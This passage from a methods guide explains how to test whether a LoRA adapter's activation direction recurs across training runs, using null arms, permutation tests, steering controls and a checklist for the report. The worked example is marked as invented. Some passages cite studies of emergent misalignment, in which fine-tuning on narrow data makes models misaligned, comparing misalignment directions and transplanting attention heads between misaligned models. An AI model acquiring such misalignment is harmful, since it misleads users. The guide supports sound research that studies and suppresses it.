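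Hunter's results are harder to reconcile with a single misalignment direction. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors for financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.746, but medical advice formed a separate group, and its cosine with profanity was −0.235. Nadaf found medical, financial and sports adapters closely aligned on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The base models differ, and Hunter took vectors from slightly different layers for different models, which can lower a cosine. Hunter had one run per condition, apart from a medical replication by another researcher, which reached a cosine of 0.853. The medical vector is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one seed, but one replication isn't enough to estimate how much the other four vectors would vary.

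The choice of which components to compare can also create spurious agreement. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the top three activation directions for insecure code with the top three for toxic text, and emphasises a strong match between the second direction in one set and the first in the other. Because there are nine possible pairs, this match should be compared with the best of the nine matches between two benign datasets.

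### Comparing the weights with the text

For the personality adapters, the most damaging comparison involved no training at all. The persona-curvature project had found that the weights of its 100 adapters partly reproduced the Big Five. It then ran the same factor analysis on the vectors it had computed from the training text. The score is the cosine between each factor's pattern of trait weights and the pattern that the Big Five predicts:

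| Factor | Adapter weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.714 | 0.772 |
| Agreeableness | 0.818 | 0.801 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.740 | 0.746 |
| Emotional Stability | 0.704 | 0.593 |
| Intellect | 0.772 | 0.745 |
| Average | 0.750 | 0.731 |

The persona-curvature wiki treats the difference of about 0.02 as noise. Neither source reached 0.85, the usual standard for a fair match, on any factor. When the project trained 100 adapters on the same text with a second base model, Qwen3-4B, the weights scored 0.742, again close to the text's 0.731. The project had wrongly predicted that the text would not reproduce the opposition between poles.

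A language model wrote all the training replies and could have reproduced the structure of English personality words in them. The Big Five pattern in the weights is therefore weak evidence about how either base model represents personality, as is the recurring table of similarities.

The text did not fully predict the individual adapters. In a separate test on 80 traits, the project tried to predict each adapter from a description of its trait. Reusing the adapter with the most similar description scored 0.564, and a trained network scored 0.599. The project set the ceiling at 0.831, based on the adapters' reproducibility. The remaining gap could come from the base model or from a weakness in the network, whose score had risen from 0.222 as the project changed its loss and trained it for longer.

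## A complete test worked through with numbers

The example below is invented, including every number not attributed to a source. An analyst trains a LoRA adapter to make a chat model ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. The training data are 400 preference pairs in which the preferred reply asks a question and the rejected one guesses. The adapter has rank 8 and modifies one 4,096 × 4,096 attention output matrix in each of 32 layers. In layer 20, nearly all the tokens most aligned with the adapter's leading output direction come just before a question to the user, so the analyst claims this direction encodes clarification.

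### Fixing the claim in advance

The claim has to name one object, which here is u*, the leading output singular vector of the original adapter's update in layer 20. For each new adapter, the analyst will compute the cosine between u* and the leading output singular vector of the update to the same matrix. Because the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary, the analyst first flips each vector, including u*, if necessary, so that its adapter's average activation shift on a fixed set of prompts has a positive component along it. The sign of the cosine is then meaningful.

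Before training anything, the analyst writes down three conditions for saying that the direction recurs and is specific to the data:

1. The new real adapters have a mean cosine of at least 0.5 with u*.
2. They score higher than each null arm, with p below 0.05.
3. Neither null arm's mean is more than half the real arm's.

Nikolich and colleagues found that leading output directions can recur almost perfectly from new random starts, so a threshold of 0.5 is reachable. The same threshold would guarantee failure for whole updates, because the fixed-A reference for those is 8/4,096, or about 0.002. The test includes the third condition because a null arm can be significantly weaker and still reproduce much of an effect.

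The analyst will also report the best match among all eight output directions, because the clarifying direction might rank second or third in some run, and comparing only the leading vector would then miss it. The best match expected by chance has a cosine of about 0.03, roughly twice that of a typical single random pair.

The analyst then trains 15 adapters, each with its own random A and data order. Five use the real pairs, and five use the same pairs with the replies swapped in exactly 200 of the 400. The last five each use a different unrelated dataset of 400 pairs with similar reply lengths. These datasets teach metric units, formal greetings, numbered steps, British spelling and rhyme. The analyst uses five datasets because five seeds on a single one would only show how u* compares with that dataset.

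### Confirming that the runs learned the behaviour

If a retrained adapter never learned to ask clarifying questions, its failure to reproduce u* is not evidence against u*. The analyst therefore tests behaviour on 200 new ambiguous requests before looking at any cosines. The base model asks a question in 9 per cent of cases and the original adapter in 76 per cent. The plan sets a minimum of 60 per cent for real runs. Four of the five reach 69 to 78 per cent. The fifth reaches only 31 per cent, so the analyst replaces it with the next seed on a list made in advance, which reaches 71 per cent. The null adapters stay between 6 and 12 per cent.

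The failed run has a cosine of 0.24 with u*. Keeping it instead of replacing it would have lowered the real arm's mean from 0.79 to 0.69 and raised the p-value against the unrelated arm from 0.004 to 0.024. The replacement is legitimate because the decision depended only on the run's behaviour, but the analyst still has to report the failure. If half of all runs failed, the claim would apply only to the half that succeeded.

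The behaviour test needs enough prompts to detect a weak adapter. According to the persona-curvature wiki, the project's blind comparisons with the base model at first used 16 prompts. An adapter had to win on 12 of them to pass, so one with a true win rate of 0.65 had a 29 per cent chance of passing. The final version used 96 prompts, which raised that chance to about 90 per cent.

Some behaviours are also hard to see in a single reply. Adapters for conscientiousness traits won only 54 per cent of their comparisons, according to the project because one reply cannot show a trait such as punctuality. The project therefore used the test to measure each adapter's strength and kept them all. With only five runs, it is simpler to exclude adapters that score below a minimum chosen in advance, provided that the test can detect the behaviour.

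### Comparing the similarities

| Arm | Cosine of each run with u* | Mean | Mean of the ten pairs within the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.81, 0.78, 0.84, 0.72, 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.12, 0.31, 0.05, 0.22, 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Unrelated datasets | 0.38, 0.45, 0.29, 0.41, 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

A random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 with u*. Even the shuffled arm averages ten times that, so all three arms would look like replications if we compared them only with random directions. We need the null arms to interpret the 0.79.

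Averaged over the 32 layers, the real adapters' whole updates have a mean cosine of 0.006 with each other. This is far below 0.79, but three times the fixed-A reference. The update cosine in layer 20 alone would be nearly useless, because a single pair can scatter by about 0.016 around its expected value. Neither the low average nor the noise in layer 20 counts against the claim, which concerns only the output side.

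The real arm passes the first condition easily. The third condition passes only narrowly, because the unrelated arm's mean is 0.38 and the limit is 0.395, half of 0.79. That mean has a standard error of about 0.03, so the test could well have failed with another five unrelated datasets. I would report how much of u* is generic rather than rely on the pass.

We can estimate this from the table. The average of five unit vectors whose pairwise cosines average 0.52 has a squared length of (5 + 20 × 0.52)/25, or 0.616. The squared cosine between u* and that average is 0.38²/0.616, or 0.23, so about 23 per cent of the squared length of u* lies along a direction that the unrelated adapters share. If the new real adapters contain the same amount of this shared direction, removing it from both them and u* leaves a cosine of (0.79 − 0.23)/(1 − 0.23), or 0.73, which would mean that most of what recurs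 is not generic.

### Why ten pairs are not ten observations

Five adapters form ten pairs, but each adapter is in four of them, so one unusual run would lower four of the ten cosines together. Shuffling labels between ten real pairs and ten null pairs gives 184,756 possible labellings, so an analyst could report a p-value of 0.000005 from only ten training runs.

The adapters are what the analyst trained independently, so the labels to permute are those of the adapters. With five real and five null adapters, there are 252 ways to choose which five to call real. For each choice, the analyst recalculates the statistic, and the p-value is the share of choices that do at least as well as the true one. For agreement within the real arm, the code is:

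```
from itertools import combinations

def agree(group):            # C is the 10 x 10 table of cosines
    return np.mean([C[i, j] for i, j in combinations(group, 2)])

obs  = agree(range(5))       # adapters 0 to 4 are the real ones
null = [agree(g) for g in combinations(range(10), 5)]
p    = np.mean([x >= obs - 1e-12 for x in null])
```

The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. The main test replaces `agree` with the group's mean cosine with u*, so it uses one number per adapter and no pairs. It also tests the claim more directly, because five new adapters could agree with each other on a direction other than u*. Every real adapter in the example has a higher cosine than every null adapter, so p is 0.004 against each null arm. The two p-values need no correction for multiple testing, because the claim requires both comparisons to succeed.

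Smaller arms allow fewer labellings, which raises the smallest possible p-value. Two arms of four allow 70 labellings, for a minimum of 1/70, or about 0.014. Two arms of three allow 20, so even perfect separation gives 0.05, which is not below the threshold.

Without a null arm, the smallest p-value the test can guarantee is much larger. Chen and colleagues prove that comparing one base model with k reruns can't give a guaranteed p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the effect and however many pairs the reruns form. Their four fine-tuned reruns formed six pairs, and the distance from the base was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns, but the guaranteed p-value was still 1/5. They later trained 20 reruns, all of which were further from the base than from each other, and reached 1/21. A comparison between two recipes with four runs each had already given a two-sided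 p-value of 1/35, so adding a second arm can give a lower p-value with fewer runs.

These p-values assume that, if the data made no difference, any of the ten adapters could equally well have been in either arm. If the null arm uses a different learning rate or loss, that assumption fails, and a low p-value might reflect only the difference in settings.

### Searching many layers

The analyst chose layer 20 after looking through all 32 layers of the original adapter. That search needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the test uses only new adapters and only layer 20. The analyst would need a correction if they compared the new adapters in every layer and reported the best layer.

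Multiplying the p-value by the number of layers is safe but makes significance harder to reach. In the example, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 32/252, or 0.13, so even the clearest result couldn't be significant. With six adapters per arm there are 924 labellings, and the minimum would be 32/924, or 0.035.

A better method is to repeat the search over layers for each of the 252 labellings. For each one, the analyst computes the difference between the arms in all 32 layers and keeps only the largest. With the real labels, the difference from the unrelated arm in layer 20 is 0.41. If no other labelling produces a difference that large in any layer, p remains 0.004.

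Searching across layers matters more when the effect is weak. Suppose the best layer's difference were only 0.15, and that 2 of the 252 labellings reached 0.15 in that layer but 19 reached it in at least one of the 32 layers. Testing that layer alone would give p = 2/252, or 0.008, but the correct p-value is 19/252, or 0.075. If the layers have very different amounts of scatter, each layer's difference should first be divided by its standard deviation across the labellings. Otherwise the noisiest layer will supply most of the maxima.

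### Using one run's direction in another

A direction may recur perfectly and still be unrelated to the behaviour. The analyst can check whether u* affects the behaviour by adding it to a model that lacks the behaviour, or by removing it from a retrained adapter that has it.

The analyst runs the base model and adds u* to the output of the attention matrix in layer 20, scaled to the average shift that the original adapter produced along u*. This raises the share of responses that contain a clarifying question from 9 to 38 per cent.

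The control is a random direction of the same length drawn from the span of the adapter's other seven output directions. Over 20 draws, the rate ranges from 7 to 15 per cent. A random direction from the whole 4,096-dimensional space would be a weaker control, because the adapter may never write to most of that space. A random direction from all eight output directions would be too similar to u*, with a typical cosine of 0.35.

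The analyst removes u* from each new real adapter by replacing its layer-20 update ΔW with (I − u*u*ᵀ)ΔW. This deletes what the adapter writes along u* without changing the base model's use of that direction. The average rate of clarifying questions across the five new adapters falls from 73 to 41 per cent. Since u* comes from the original adapter, the result also shows that a direction found in one run affects how often adapters from other runs ask clarifying questions.

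Matching the control is harder for removal. Suppose u* carries 40 per cent of the squared norm of each layer-20 update. A random direction among the remaining seven dimensions would carry only about 9 per cent, so removing it would have less effect simply because it takes away less of the update. The analyst therefore removes about five of those seven dimensions together, chosen at random, to match the norm lost by removing u*. Over 20 such choices, the average rate stays between 66 and 74 per cent. Removing u* gives a lower rate than all 20, so p = 1/21, or 0.048.

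Haseeb and Tahir carried out a transfer of this kind between their three misaligned models, replacing the outputs of three attention heads in one model with the outputs of the same heads in another. The transplanted outputs restored 59 to 119 per cent of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. The test covered only nine prompts, but it is much better evidence of a shared function than the overlap in head locations. Haseeb and Tahir also cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who used a direction from one misaligned model to suppress misalignment in another.

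### A steering control that first went wrong

A control can easily contain the effect it is meant to exclude, as happened in the persona-curvature project. According to *What the stage-two shared direction does*, the project's first control for the average of its second-stage adapters mixed the same 134 adapters with random plus and minus signs. The sign-balanced control described in the previous section was the second attempt.

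By chance there were 16 more minus signs than plus signs, and the control had a cosine of −0.524 with the average. The imbalance is small, but the adapters' shared part adds up over the 16 extra minus signs, while their individual parts mostly cancel. With 134 signs and an average pairwise cosine of 0.145 between adapters, the expected cosine for this imbalance is about −0.51.

The control had roughly the same effect as the treatment, but weaker and with the sign reversed. At strength +4, the average made 46 per cent of answers open in character, while the control had no such effect. At −4, the control made 29 per cent of answers open in character.

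The balanced control had a cosine of 0.084 with the average, and at most 4 per cent of answers opened in character at any strength. If the project had tested the first control only at positive strengths, that control would have appeared to have no effect.

Random mixtures have the same problem when a few components dominate. The persona-curvature wiki describes a control from the project's earlier set of 100 adapters that shuffled the first principal component's weights among the traits. This control still had a cosine of 0.45 with that component, and the project removed the first three components from it before using it. Reports should always include the cosine between a control and the tested direction, which is quick to compute.

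The project measured noise with three runs at strength zero, which leaves the model unmodified. All three always chose the most probable next token, so their outputs should have been identical, but small differences in GPU arithmetic made the rate of first-person words vary from 36.1 to 42.8 per thousand. The average adapter raised the rate to 46.4 at strength 1, above that range, while the balanced control stayed between 34.9 and 41.7 at every nonzero strength.

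Steering vectors with equal norms can damage the model by different amounts. In the earlier set, steering along the first component destroyed the model's coherence at a quarter of the strength that the matched control needed. *Steering the unnamed direction* reports a case where a control did more damage than the chosen direction. It compared a direction chosen to be far from every trait word with two controls, a random direction from the same subspace and a mixture with the same weights shuffled across traits. At strength −2, the model got stuck repeating itself in 2 of 24 answers with the chosen direction, 8 with the random one and none with the shuffled one. The chosen direction looks safe compared with the random control and slightly harmful compared with the shuffled one, though 2 answers against none is too few to tell. An analyst should measure damage separately from the behaviour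 and use more than one kind of control.

### What each pattern of results permits

The first row below is the worked example, and the other rows vary its numbers to show how the verdict would change. The first three columns of numbers are mean cosines with u*, and the last is the rate of clarifying questions when the analyst adds u* or a control direction to the base model.

| Real | Shuffled | Unrelated | u* / control | What the analyst can say |
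|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 38% / 11% | The direction recurs, depends on the labels and promotes the behaviour. About a quarter of it is generic. |
| 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 38% / 11% | The same, with little sign of a generic part. |
| 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 38% / 11% | Coherent preference training of many kinds produces the direction. It promotes clarification, but the name is too narrow. |
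| 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 10% / 11% | The prompts or replies produce the direction without correct labels. It probably reflects the topic. |
| 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 12% / 11% | Fine-tuning this base model with this recipe is enough. The claim about clarification fails. |
| 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 12% / 11% | The direction is a reproducible mark of this training, with no detected effect on the behaviour. |
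| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 38% / 11% | The original direction works, but other runs reach the behaviour in other ways. |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 10% / 11% | The direction belongs to one run, and there is no evidence that it matters. |
| 0.48, with three runs near 0.8 and two near 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 38% / 11% | The mean is misleading. The direction may have changed rank in two runs, or there may be two solutions. |

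All of these verdicts assume that the real runs learned the behaviour. If they didn't, the result is inconclusive whatever the cosines are.

A direction can recur without having a detectable effect. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning with LoRA. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations together, to find features much stronger in one model than in the other. The features recurred across seeds, but in 100 paired test cases, removing them had no detectable effect on the task beyond that of removing random features of matched magnitude.

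They also trained crosscoders on the base model against itself. No such features appeared when the activations on both sides were identical. When the sides came from different halves of the data, 50 to 200 times as many appeared as in the real comparison, and they were about as stable across seeds. There was no fine-tuning, so a difference in the data alone can produce features that pass a seed test.

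### Errors that leave no trace

Pulici and colleagues describe four mistakes in their experiments with Wikipedia adapters. None stopped a run or caused an error message, and each gave a clean result that the researchers were ready to report.

The first was the 1,024-token limit described in the previous section, which cut off the answers. The damage was greater in subjects where more articles lost every answer, a share that ranged from 4 per cent in law to 80 per cent in biology. In a recurrence test, the same fault could make a direction disappear because the text that teaches the behaviour would not be included in the loss.

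They had also left a penalty on repeated words in their evaluation code. Some saved scores included the penalty and others did not. They attributed the differences to randomness in the compressed model, but once the settings matched, all 150 scores repeated exactly. A behaviour check that compares new runs with saved scores for the original adapter could fail because of the same kind of mismatch in settings.

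A scaling mistake made merging adapters appear to lower the score much more than it did. To merge N adapters, the code multiplied both factors of each adapter by 1/N, which scaled each update by 1/N² instead of 1/N. The merged adapter's score, relative to that of the individual adapters, fell smoothly from 0.82 with four articles to 0.62 with 32, and this drop was attributed to merging itself. With the correct scale, the relative scores were 1.00 and 0.95.

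The last error was that they trained the adapters on a model compressed to 4 bits per weight but tested recall of facts on a 16-bit version. Testing at 4 bits reduced the adapters' gain in recall by 0.045, to 0.094. It also changed whether the confidence interval excluded zero in eight of the 22 comparisons of merged or jointly trained adapters with random ones.

*Steering, judging and the ceiling on both* reports that the persona-curvature project's steering code left out the LoRA scale of 2, so a nominal strength of one adapter was really half that. The project also had to discard three steering runs because the model's reasoning mode was on by default.

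Chen and colleagues found that rebuilding one of their feature maps on a different GPU architecture moved it about as far as changing the training seed did. They had reported that more runs fell outside the rerun range as preference training steps increased, from none of four to two and then all four. When they built every map on one architecture, the counts were three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim.

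A study with no reruns should also say so. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), on fine-tuning language models as tutors, says that it did not fix its seed and trained each condition only once. Its main result was a failure in 100 per cent of cases at every rank, which seed variation is unlikely to explain, but it makes no claim about small differences between ranks.

A report of a recurrence test should include:

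- the direction, layer, side, measure, sign convention and thresholds, and when the analyst fixed them;
- the base model, its numerical precision, the library versions and the GPU type;
- for every run, the seeds for the starting weights and the data order, with a checksum of A before the first step;
- the scale, loss, learning rate and number of steps that each run recorded, not the planned values;
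- the number of prompt and answer tokens that reached the loss after truncation, for each arm;
- every adapter trained, including failed and replaced runs, with its behaviour score;
- the norm of each update and how far A moved;
- every cosine with the original direction, beside chance, the fixed-A reference where it applies, and both null arms;
- what the analyst permuted, how many labellings there were, and how many layers and directions the search covered;
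- for steering, the true strength relative to a trained adapter, the control's cosine with the tested direction, the results at strength zero, the damage to unrelated answers and the decoding settings.
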